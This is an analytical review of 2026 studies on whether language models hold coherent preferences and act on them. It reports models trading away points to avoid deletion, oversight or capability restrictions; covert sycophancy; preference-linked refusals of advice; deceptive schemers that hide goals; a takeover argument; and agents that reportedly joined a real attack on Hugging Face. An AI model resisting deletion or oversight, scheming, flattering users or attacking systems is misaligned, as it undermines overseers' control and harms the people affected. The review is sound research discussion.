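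A response counted as coherent if it changed substantially and never reversed direction as the intensity rose. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and outcome qualified. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved gradually away from the three points as the capability restrictions grew. The other four were abrupt switches. Three involved deletion (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), and one involved the loss of computing capacity (GPT-4o).

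The low count doesn't show that the other 43 responses were incoherent. Mikaelson and colleagues classed 26 of them as "no trade-off", and in 14 of those the share of the model's main choice didn't change between intensity 0 and intensity 10. A model that takes the three points at every intensity is following the prompt's instructions, and a utility function that values only points represents its choices perfectly.

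They classed the remaining 17 responses as weak, but several were large. In four versions of the game, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's main choice ranged from 0 to 100%, yet this still counted as weak because the share sometimes moved the wrong way. Like strict monotonicity, the rule rejects a response for even a small dip. A fairer count would exclude the models whose share never moved and measure the size of the wrong-way steps in the rest.

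A further experiment tested whether models avoid these outcomes only because the outcomes would prevent them from scoring later. If so, models told that this is the final round should stop avoiding them. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. GPT-4o became more averse to oversight, and the intensity at which it gave up the three points half the time fell from 7.3 to 3.8. It is unclear why the end of the game would have that effect. GPT-5's response to capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant, but this may be because Mikaelson and colleagues collected fewer answers this time, only 10 per intensity. The fitted slope barely changed, from −0.20 to −0.16.

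### Two ways to price a hotel room

A utility function measured in dollars must have the same values however it is elicited. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this with models' judgments about a user's preferences, not the models' own. They gave each model a short description of what a user cares about and asked for the most that the user would pay for an item. They also presented two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to leave the user indifferent between them.

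Suppose the model says that the user would pay at most $420 for a morning flight and $300 for an evening flight, and the tickets cost $400 and $250. The morning flight then leaves the user $20 better off and the evening flight $50, so the evening fare could rise by $30 before the user was indifferent between them. If the model is then asked how much the evening fare would have to change to make the user indifferent, and it says the fare would have to fall by $40, this implies that the user prefers the morning flight, which contradicts the model's earlier answers.

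Ford and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are later versions of models in the ladder tests. They asked 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, 15 times each. They grouped the questions into nine sets by type of item and description of the user. For each set, they looked for the dollar values that best fitted all the answers, without assuming anything about why one item should be worth more than another. For five models, no assignment of values fitted any of the nine sets, even allowing for random variation. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true of four sets.

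The typical error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotel rooms. For Claude Opus 4.8, this meant about $17 on a flight and $109 on a hotel room. Most disagreements changed the amount but not which option was preferred. Answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite options in 6 of 48 comparisons for Opus and 1 of 48 for GPT-5.5, although the amounts differed reliably in more than 80% of comparisons for both models.

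The number of rejected sets isn't a good guide to which model is most coherent. Qwen had the fewest, but it also had the largest error on hotel rooms, so its answers probably varied too much for the tests to detect the inconsistency. The three proprietary models had errors of 19% to 20% on hotel rooms, smaller than those of the three open models. There was no such pattern on flights.

These results provide little direct evidence about whether a model has goals. Someone with stable preferences could still misjudge what a stranger would pay, and give incompatible estimates when asked in two different ways. Ford and colleagues used only one wording for each kind of question and had no human participants for comparison. They note that people's stated willingness to pay also depends on framing. The results matter more for software that fits a utility function to such judgments and then uses it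 to book a flight.

### The same game in another setting

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and keeps all of it if the other player rejects the offer. A player who cares only about money should therefore offer nothing. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, had openly available models play the game with different sums and three kinds of prompt: one asked the model to advise the player who divides the money (Player A), one described the game in the third person and asked the model to act as Player A, and one addressed the model directly as a participant. The table gives the estimated offers as a share of the sum.

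| Model | Advising Player A | Acting as Player A | Addressed directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |

The size of the pot made no meaningful difference, which Cook and colleagues take as a sign of consistent preferences. The description had little effect on the first three models and a large effect on the last two. Llama 4 Scout's change is defensible, because an adviser serves someone else's interests, while a player may be generous with its own money. The difference between Mistral Small's offers of 51% and 29% is harder to justify, because the model plays the same role in both cases.

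Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount, and receives the full market price if the buyer refuses. The payoffs have the same structure, but offers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models stopped offering anything. This doesn't show that the models' preferences are unstable. A person with stable preferences might share $100 with a stranger but refuse to give a bank a discount, because she cares about the stranger and not the bank.

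Knowledge of published experiments may also explain some of the generosity. Phi 4's stated justification for one offer of 40% was that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. That is a good reason in the better-known ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing, but in the dictator game a rejection does not reduce what the first player gets. The disguise may have worked partly because it stopped models from recognising the game.

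Personas had surprisingly little effect on most models. Cook and colleagues assigned seven models 60 fictional characters, such as a 54-year-old secretary from Georgia, and collected about 25,000 answers from each model. The character explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% in any other model's. The "evil" persona that Gilg and colleagues used had a much larger effect on choices between tasks, perhaps because its description specifies what the character wants, which a job and a home town don't.

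The format of the answer can affect how strongly a model seems to prefer something. In a small test from March 2026, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between twelve tasks, including writing a poem, designing a water filter, planning a pandemic and doing nothing. In one format they answered freely, and in the other they had to select an option. Both models rated the same tasks above doing nothing, and the same tasks below it, in both formats, but the size of the difference often changed. Free answers allowed a model to refuse to choose between two harmful tasks, which made the ratings of those tasks less certain, though this didn't explain every difference. The test used five wordings of the question but pooled their results, so it can't show how much the wording mattered.

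### General principles and particular cases

A model may endorse a principle and then choose against it. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions about topics such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas, with ten paraphrases of each, and paired them with concrete cases. They compared how often a model endorsed a principle with how often its choices followed it. If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten paraphrases but follows it in half of the cases, the deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models. Gu and colleagues left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

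Several of the deviations are not contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It would swerve a car to save five pedestrians if this killed one other person, but not if it killed two. A single utility function can produce all three answers. If each life saved counts as 1 and each death caused by swerving counts as −3, swerving is worth 5 − 3 = 2 when it kills one person and 5 − 6 = −1 when it kills two. Gu and colleagues instead interpret the refusal to swerve as a switch from utilitarian to duty-based ethics.

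In another example, the general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. The model then chose a partner in the roles of Peter and Kate, who had the same looks and income. As Peter it chose the better-looking candidate, and as Kate the richer one. The general question is about what other people do, so the answer isn't a statement of the model's own preference. The difference between Peter's and Kate's choices is more interesting, because only the chooser's gender had changed, yet the model explained Kate's choice by compatibility and did not mention her gender.

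Gu and colleagues also report a larger KL divergence, another measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, for GPT-4.1 (0.697) than for Gemini (0.424). They conclude that context changes GPT's underlying principles more deeply. This doesn't follow, because KL divergence is calculated from the same answer frequencies and is more sensitive to changes that start near 0% or 100%. For example, a 40-point fall gives a divergence of 0.69 if it starts at 95%, but 0.35 if it starts at 75%. GPT-4.1 may have given more one-sided answers to the general questions.

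### Whether the results conflict with coherence at scale

The original scaling result from Mazeika and colleagues concerned whether one ranking fits a model's answers to one kind of question, after pooling the two orders of the options. Most of these studies test something else. A model can pass the original test and still fail Ford and colleagues' requirement that its dollar amounts add up. It can also rank outcomes consistently and then choose differently as a trader than as a player in a game. These failures don't count against the model if a coherence-based definition requires only a consistent ranking within one format, but they do if it requires preferences that are strong in Paleka's sense, at least where the change of context was irrelevant.

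Clear preferences seem to survive best. Models nearly always recognise the better rung of a ladder of options, their likes and dislikes among very different tasks survive a change of format, and their two ways of pricing an item seldom imply opposite choices. The strength of a preference is much less stable. This fits Buchanan and Foster's finding that preferences are unstable mainly near indifference, but near-indifference can't explain every case. Ajayi and colleagues describe reversals with win rates close to 0 or 1, and Mistral Small's offers changed by 22 points when only the description of its part changed.

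Ajayi and colleagues do challenge the earlier result about scale, since they used the same kind of question and many of the same outcomes. But they mostly compared models by size, within one family of three, while Mazeika and colleagues compared 23 models by their scores on an academic exam. A correlation across 23 models can hold even if a small model is more coherent than a larger one in the same family. The new results cast doubt on whether greater capability reliably produces the stricter kind of coherence, but they do not show that the original correlation was wrong. To settle the matter, researchers would have to apply both sets of measures to the same large group of models, with and without reasoning, and separately count flat curves, small dips and falls that cross 50%.

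## Whether measured preferences guide what models do

People who want something are disposed to act to get it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire is based on this link. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called trying to get something the primitive sign of wanting it. The link allows exceptions, since someone may crave a mango without being willing to go out and buy one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) considers both dispositions to act and internal representations when asking whether language models have beliefs and desires.

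A model could rank outcomes with perfect coherence without the ranking affecting anything else it does. It would then be coherent without being an agent, and a definition that treats coherence as sufficient for agency would wrongly count it as one. An interpretationist would also have little reason to ascribe desires to it, because those desires would explain only its answers to questions about outcomes.

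A preference could affect, among other things, how hard a model works, what it advises, what it refuses to do, and which task it chooses.

### Offering a model what it prefers

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested models' effort. This is the competition experiment mentioned earlier, which Ackerman also described in a forum post. They used seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and four kinds of outcome. Three kinds were rescues of some number of people of one religion, people of one nationality, or animals of one species. The fourth was political proposals, such as a larger child tax credit or a total ban on abortion.

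Zhou and Ackerman had each model compare pairs of outcomes, then used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to fit a utility function for each model and each kind of outcome. These functions predicted an average of 94.4% of choices on pairs held back from fitting, and never less than 88.9%. The utilities also rose almost perfectly with the number of people or animals saved.

The researchers then told each model that it was entering a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. The model had to write an essay, an abstract for a grant proposal or a report on what went wrong in an incident, or translate a Chinese passage. For each comparison, it wrote two texts from prompts that differed only in the outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text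 was better without seeing the outcomes.

If the models' preferences worked as incentives, the texts for preferred outcomes should have won clearly more than half the time. They won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. No model did reliably better on any task.

This result means little unless the models could have written better and the judges could have noticed. Zhou and Ackerman therefore tried three other changes:

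- Both prompts offered funding for a children's hospital, but one also urged the model to do its very best.
- Both prompts offered the hospital funding, but one called the model "world-class" at the task and the other called it "skilled".
- One prompt offered a harmful outcome, such as research into bioweapons that target ethnic groups, and the other offered no outcome. The researchers removed refusals before judging.

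The table shows how often the text from the first prompt in each pair won, leaving out ties.

| Difference between the prompts | Essay | Grant abstract | Incident report | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Urging or no urging | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
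| Harmful outcome or none | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

Urging also changed features that the researchers could measure without the judges. For instance, incident reports grew by about 66 words. When only the model's preference for the outcome differed, no feature changed reliably once the researchers corrected for the number of features tested.

### Were the models already doing their best?

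One reader of the forum post suggested that the models might already write as well as they can, so an incentive couldn't improve their writing. Ackerman replied that urging did improve it. Texts for preferred outcomes were also no better than texts from the hospital prompt without urging, winning 48.6% of the time.

This reply works for the writing tasks but not for the researchers' further tests on mathematics and coding. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, models solved 57.7% with a preferred outcome at stake, 59.5% with a dispreferred one and 57.3% with none. Urging the models hadn't raised scores on these problems either, so a preferred outcome was unlikely to raise them.

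Even for writing, improvement under urging doesn't quite prove that the models had been holding back. Urging them not to settle for an adequate essay gave them information about what the user wanted. A model that had already been trying to write a suitable essay might have written a longer one only because its idea of what was suitable had changed.

Another objection is that the models could tell that the sponsor was fictional. Ackerman answered that harmful outcomes did change the writing in similar prompts, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. The first point is weak, because training against helping with weapons could make a model react to the word "bioweapons" whether or not it believed in the sponsor. The written reasoning is better evidence, though only for models that reason before writing. Zhou and Ackerman tested the essays with such reasoning,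 and preferred outcomes still made no difference.

A further difficulty comes from the comparison between high and low utilities. Suppose that more effort raises the chance of winning by q, that the outcome is worth u more to the model than no outcome, and that the effort costs it c. Trying harder is then worthwhile if

q · u > c.

If effort has no downside for the model, any outcome that is better than nothing justifies full effort. A perfect maximiser of expected utility would then work as hard to save one cockroach as to save 60 people, and the two texts would be equally good. The fitted utilities can't be used to tell which outcomes are better than nothing, because their zero point is arbitrary.

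This can't fully explain the result if the models could have put in more effort, because the prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't produce better writing than a prompt with nothing at stake. But the calculation suggests that the clearest test would use outcomes that a model ranks below no outcome at all, since its preferences would then favor writing badly even if they gave no weight to saving effort.

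Some of the political proposals may be outcomes of this kind. Among the 10% of pairs with the widest gap in utility, texts for the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. Ackerman traced an effect among the widest gaps to the political proposals, where the models seemed to write worse texts for proposals they ranked low. The evidence is weak, because there was no reliable trend across the full range of gaps and one group in ten can easily stand out by chance. But it is consistent with the result for harmful outcomes, and models may put less effort into outcomes they are averse to without putting more into those they favour.

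### Advice and refusals

Preferences predict advice much better. For *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested five unnamed leading models on 72 entities that could receive donations. They measured preferences by asking the models to compare pairs of entities and, for half of the entities, to give a complete ranking. The two methods agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

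In separate conversations, a user asked which of two entities to give money to. The models' advice closely followed their preferences, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

The models' preferences could therefore affect where a user's money goes, but the advice is weaker evidence that the models want anything. If a model judges that one charity does more good than another, it can name that charity in both answers without caring which one gets the money. The prompt also said that the user understood the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to give their own opinions.

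The models often refused to give this advice, and they refused more often for entities they liked less. The rank correlations between preference and refusal ranged from 0.57 to 0.83. Their explanations also varied with preference. In three of the models, 51% to 61% of refusals for the least preferred quarter of entities called the donation a personal decision, compared with 96% to 99% for the most preferred quarter.

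These models had no uniform policy of staying out of users' donations. That supports the idea that preferences guide refusals, but a common cause could also explain the correlation between the two. For example, controversy around an organisation might lead a model both to rank it low and to avoid recommending it, without the ranking causing the refusal.

The researchers also tested whether preferences affected performance. A user asked for help in a competition where each correct answer would earn money for one of the entities. The questions came from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no reliable difference.

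For one of the two models that did better, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The rank correlation between preference and accuracy was still 0.64, because a rank correlation measures how regularly accuracy rises with preference, not how far it rises.

On longer tasks that involved using tools or solving hacking challenges, no model did reliably better for the entities it preferred. The researchers used only ten entities for these tasks and warn that they could have missed a small effect. When they restricted the BoolQ results to the same ten entities, only one model still showed an effect, and the difference between simple and complex tasks was not reliable. The results therefore don't show that preferences matter only on simple questions.

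Refusals to answer the BoolQ questions were less consistent than refusals to give advice. One model refused more often when the money would go to an entity it liked less, while another did the opposite. The first model sometimes objected that answering would be cheating, and did so more often when it disliked the beneficiary. Helping someone cheat is no worse when the money goes to a charity the model likes less, so this probably wasn't its whole reason for refusing.

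### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies of "revealed" preferences often measured hypothetical choices. Gu and colleagues, for example, used imaginary driving dilemmas. Wang and colleagues instead had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose.

In one experiment, models chose between a task with some number of items and the same task with twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. For the same amount of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. This difference was larger in more capable models, especially among those that always reason before answering (a correlation of 0.83 across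 nine models).

Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but a long list of conversions also gives a model more chances to make a mistake, while a metaphor has no correct answer. Models rewarded for accuracy in training might choose the shorter list for that reason. A preference would still guide their choice, but it would be a preference for accuracy rather than an aversion to tedium.

Another experiment compared models' choices with what they wrote when they could pick any topic. Each model wrote 20 essays, and a language model turned some of these into questions of the kind people post on Quora, such as what is so special about fungi. When models had to choose between these questions and real ones from the site, nearly all of them most often chose the questions based on the essays. This is fairly good evidence for a disposition that appears in more than one setting. The disposition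 may be quite general, though, since 84% of the essays were contemplative and the models also liked real questions that called for explaining a concept.

Models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The estimated effect was 310 points on the Elo scale, which means that a model choosing between two otherwise equally attractive questions would pick the more comfortable one about 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues describe this as covert sycophancy, in which the model stays silent to avoid displeasing the user. But their prompt required the model to leave one of the two questions unanswered, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would evade an uncomfortable question if a user asked only that one.

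In the last experiment, models chose between pieces of professional work from different industries. They tended to prefer scientific and technical work to real estate. The researchers stopped each answer after 300 tokens, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

Having to do the work may not make a model's choice more revealing. Experimental economists pay people according to their choices because people care about the money, but whether a model cares which task it does next is what Wang and colleagues are trying to find out. Their design does link the choice to what the model does next, so someone who let a model pick its own work would get more essays on fungi and fewer sorted lists.

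Models' choices also depend on whether a task is listed first or last. On the professional tasks, models without reasoning had an average position bias of 417 Elo points, enough to make a model choose the task in the favoured position 92% of the time when it likes both tasks equally. For models with reasoning, the average was 101 points, which corresponds to 64%. Wang and colleagues remove this bias when they calculate preferences, but it still affects which task a model actually does. Each experiment also used only one wording and no personas, so it can't show that the preferences are strong in Paleka's sense. Gilg and colleagues had already found that a persona can change such choices and that researchers can steer them by intervening inside the model.

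### Saying that a task is motivating

A reader of Ackerman's forum post pointed to another study as evidence that models do act on their preferences. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, all now old, to rate how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks, on a scale that went up to 100. In separate sessions, the models chose between pairs of these tasks. When a model chose the same task both times it saw a pair, its rating for that task was on average 12 points higher than its rating for the other. When it switched, the ratings did not reliably differ.

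The researchers told the models in the prompt that they would have to carry out the task they chose, but stopped the output before the models began. As evidence about choice, the result is close to what Wang and colleagues found with professional tasks. It also shows that a model's description of its own motivation can predict what it chooses.

The link with effort is less clear. A model's rating of a task beforehand correlated at 0.33 with the quality of the work and at 0.31 with the effort put into it, as rated by another language model. Ackerman replied to the reader that a model's rating of a task may be a prediction of how well it will do. This is plausible because the tasks included some that a language model can't complete, such as counting to a billion. If a model rates such a task low and then does it badly, its inability explains both the rating and the result.

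Nahum and colleagues also changed the motivation while keeping the task the same. Models chose a task more often when promised $1,000 for completing it, but promises and other encouragement improved the work of only some models. When the prompt said that there was no point in trying hard, models avoided the task, and they put in less effort when they had to do it. That sentence is almost an instruction to do less, so it resembles the urging in the competition experiment more than it resembles an incentive. The promise of money is more informative because it affected choice more consistently than effort.

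### What equal effort counts against

A translator who prefers poems to contracts may translate both with equal care and still take the poem whenever she has a choice. Her equal care doesn't show that she has no preference, because her job requires it. Post-training may have a similar effect on models by rewarding good work on any subject. The researchers at the AI Security Institute suggest that training for helpfulness may override preferences when a user asks for help. They also suggest that the preferences may be mere associations from the training text, which could produce a consistent ranking but have little influence on what a model does.

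The competition experiment is harder to explain away than the translator's equal care, because in the competition good work was a means to an outcome. If the translator badly wanted to save 1,000 people, and believed that they would live only if her translation won a prize, she would do everything she could to improve it. A model that doesn't respond to such an offer may not believe it, or training may have fixed how hard the model works. Otherwise, the obvious explanation is that the model doesn't want the outcome in the way she does. Mazeika and colleagues found that capable models assign value to the means to outcomes they value, but those models were only answering questions. The models in the competition didn't treat writing well as a means to the outcome.

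The absence of an effect on effort is therefore evidence against interpreting the fitted utilities as goals that a model will pursue by any means it has. It isn't much evidence against preferences between tasks, because a model can act on those by choosing a task, without working out how its conduct will affect the rest of the world. A test that predicts one sort of behaviour may also fail to predict another, which is why *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) calls for measures specific to a task and a behaviour.

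None of these studies attached outcomes from a model's own ranking to a choice between tasks. Suppose a model could write either of two essays, one of which would save 1,000 people and the other a single jellyfish. If it chose the essay that would save the people but would have written both equally well, its ranking of outcomes would guide what it chose to do, but not how hard it worked. If it chose the topic it liked better or the essay listed first, its ranking would not have guided its choice, even though following the ranking took no extra effort.

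## Whether incoherent preferences make AI systems less dangerous

A model that writes no better when 1,000 lives depend on its essay doesn't look like a machine that would do anything to reach its goals. Prompt-dependent preferences may seem reassuring for a similar reason, since a model that wants different things in different conversations can hardly carry out a long plan against humanity. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

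1. The gravest outcomes, such as an AI system taking control from humans, require the system to pursue one wrong goal for a long time.
2. A system with incoherent preferences doesn't keep pursuing one goal.
3. So incoherent preferences make those outcomes less likely.

The conclusion concerns only one kind of risk. Someone who accepts it can still expect incoherent systems to cause plenty of accidents.

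### The hot mess theory

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein gave an early version of this argument in a 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. Many people fear that a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips would overthrow governments to make more. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a machine would also have to be "supercoherent", meaning far more coherent in its behaviour than any person or institution. People seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth, yet they change their goals and undermine their own plans. He proposed that the more intelligent something is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be.

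To test this, he recruited 14 people with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 things to compare, including machine learning models, animals, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Living creatures that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and the same was true of institutions and of machine learning models.

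The survey measured opinions, and Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas. Raters had to consider how well a single fixed utility function explains something's behaviour, but also how far the thing avoids undermining itself. A large company that pursues many compatible aims might do badly on the first and well on the second. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that clever creatures may look less coherent only because observers understand fewer of their plans.

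Even if the rankings are right, they may not be reassuring. People may be less coherent than sea anemones, but they are much more dangerous to other species. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that what something can achieve depends roughly on its capability multiplied by the share of that capability it uses coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while the share falls from 80% to 30%, the product still rises from 8 to 30.

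### Dividing errors into bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, 2026) used measurements rather than opinions. The researchers gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into bias and variance. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, so it reflects consistent mistakes. Variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average.

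error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means that its answers are right on average and all its error comes from variation between them. The score doesn't measure whether the model has a single utility function, but an earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* called the ratio "incoherence", which made the two ideas easy to confuse.

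Error-incoherence can rise while a model improves. Suppose a model has a squared bias of .04 and a variance of .12. Its error-incoherence is the variance divided by the sum of the two, .12/.16, or .75. A better model has a squared bias of .005 and a variance of .03, which gives .03/.035, or .86. The better model has less of both kinds of error and less than a quarter of the total. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its squared bias is an eighth of the first model's, while its variance is a quarter.

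In programming tasks, the ratio can equal a model's success rate. Hägele and colleagues recorded which of a task's automatic tests a model's code passed. If a model passes one such test with probability p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so the ratio of variance to the total is p. Error-incoherence is therefore .9 for a model that passes the test 90% of the time and .1 for one that passes it 10% of the time.

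With many tests, the ratio also depends on how the failures are distributed. If a model always passes half the tests and never passes the others, it scores 0. If it passes every test half the time, it scores 0.5, although it passes just as many tests on average.

### Length, difficulty and size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. These models all date from 2025 and are now well behind the leading ones. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), academic exam questions (MMLU), 500 real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

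Their most robust finding is that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, since models tend to reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They split a model's attempts at each science question at the median amount of reasoning, and its attempts at each software problem by number of actions. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although they were about as successful as the shorter ones.

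Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models had less of both kinds of error on MMLU, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such rise on the hardest questions.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by taking small steps downhill. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

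Averaging several answers reduced error-incoherence, as statistical theory predicts. For the model with a squared bias of .04 and a variance of .12, averaging four independent answers would cut the variance to .03 and the ratio of variance to total error from .75 to .43. Averaging doesn't help when a model takes actions it can't undo.

A larger reasoning budget also slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This casts doubt on the idea that long reasoning causes inconsistent errors, since a larger budget should then have increased error-incoherence. Models may instead reason longer on attempts where they are already unsure. But the evidence isn't decisive, because a larger budget may also give a model more chances to correct itself.

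A critic on the forum LessWrong offered another explanation for the difference between long and short attempts. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a longer one can support more. The difference would then come from the questions, not from a tendency of models to become erratic during long attempts. If either explanation is right, we can't infer from these results that a capable model will become erratic whenever its task is long.

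### Which randomness the scores include

In most of the tests, only the random draw of tokens changed between attempts. For GPQA and MMLU, Hägele and colleagues also changed the example questions placed before the real one. They used ten sets of examples and collected three answers with each. In the experiment with the bowl-shaped function, the networks always chose the most probable token, and only the starting point changed. The researchers didn't vary the persona or reword the questions.

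A model can therefore have no variance in such a test and still depend entirely on its prompt. Suppose the correct choice is the sonnet and the temperature is zero. The model always picks the sonnet by default and always picks the spreadsheet when prompted to act as an accountant. If testers treat the two prompts as separate questions, there is no variance, so the model's error-incoherence is 0. If they treat the persona as random variation within one question, squared bias and variance are both .25, so error-incoherence is .5.

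The experiments thus provide little evidence about whether prompt-dependent preferences make models safer. Under the first scoring method, a model that switches goals whenever its persona changes would look like a model that consistently pursues a wrong goal, which is the kind people worry about most.

### What errors reveal about goals

Hägele and colleagues compare bias to the pursuit of a wrong goal and variance to an industrial accident. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, another critique on LessWrong, objects that a system can also be consistently wrong because it lacks an ability. A pupil who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will give the same wrong answer every time without pursuing a wrong goal. The smallest networks were consistently off target because they couldn't imitate the program well enough. Most of the bias on science questions presumably also comes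 from ignorance, so the fall in bias mainly shows that larger models know more.

The critique also notes that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have a very high error-incoherence, but that is little evidence of whether it would pursue a goal against human interests. Conversely, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly consistent.

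One of the researchers conceded in the comments that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, which he and his colleagues revised, but he defended the paper. In his view, it is much better for a model's errors to be mostly variance, because any unintended goal the model pursues is then less likely to stay the same across runs or over time.

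He also denied that the paper ignores deceptive schemers, models that hide a goal until they can act on it. He argued that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended, so its errors would count as bias. This is true if testers measure the outcomes the schemer cares about. But a schemer taking a science exam has good reason to answer honestly. Its remaining errors would be ordinary mistakes, and its score could match an honest model's.

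Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a system that moves from one state to the next, and only a tiny share of such systems optimise a fixed objective. The critique answers that only a tiny share produce grammatical English either, yet training reliably finds some that do. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and said he meant that each of these properties takes work to achieve. Since AI companies are working hard on models that can finish long tasks, the theoretical point gives little reason to expect failure. Sohl-Dickstein replied that companies are trying to reduce errors in general rather than any particular kind, so the remaining errors could still be mostly variance.

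The ratio may be relevant to dangerous goals. One commenter argued that a very capable model with the wrong objective should fail in the same way each time, because it would know the best way to pursue that objective. If capable models fail in varied ways instead, that is weak evidence that they aren't models of this kind. The commenter also considered a model that picks an objective at random and then pursues it, but thought such a model would be unstable because it would have to remember what it had picked. A language model can easily remember its objective, since its context can contain a record of it.

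### How long a goal has to last

The second premise of the argument doesn't specify how long a system would have to keep its goal. A model that wants one thing in one conversation and another in the next has incoherent preferences overall. But if the agent is the conversation, as Goldstein suggests it may be, each agent could still pursue its own goal to the end. Whether this is enough for a catastrophe depends on how much a model can do in a single run. A model can't do much in three minutes, but it might do a great deal in a run that lasts for days and gives it access to a company's computers.

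The best-known measurements of AI performance on long tasks are in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the evaluation organisation METR last updated in May 2026. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that it is predicted to complete half of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces values from METR's data, lists a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours). METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than this.

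These are software tasks with goals set by someone else. They show that a model can pursue a goal through many steps, but not that it keeps any goal of its own. That is still a problem for the second premise. The models come from the same families whose preferences change with wording and persona, so whatever causes those changes doesn't prevent sustained work. Inconsistent failures don't prevent it either, since a model can fail in a different way each time and still succeed on half of its attempts.

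In August 2026 METR also reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined a real attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. This is evidence of sustained, harmful activity, whether or not the agents would have shown the same preferences in another setting.

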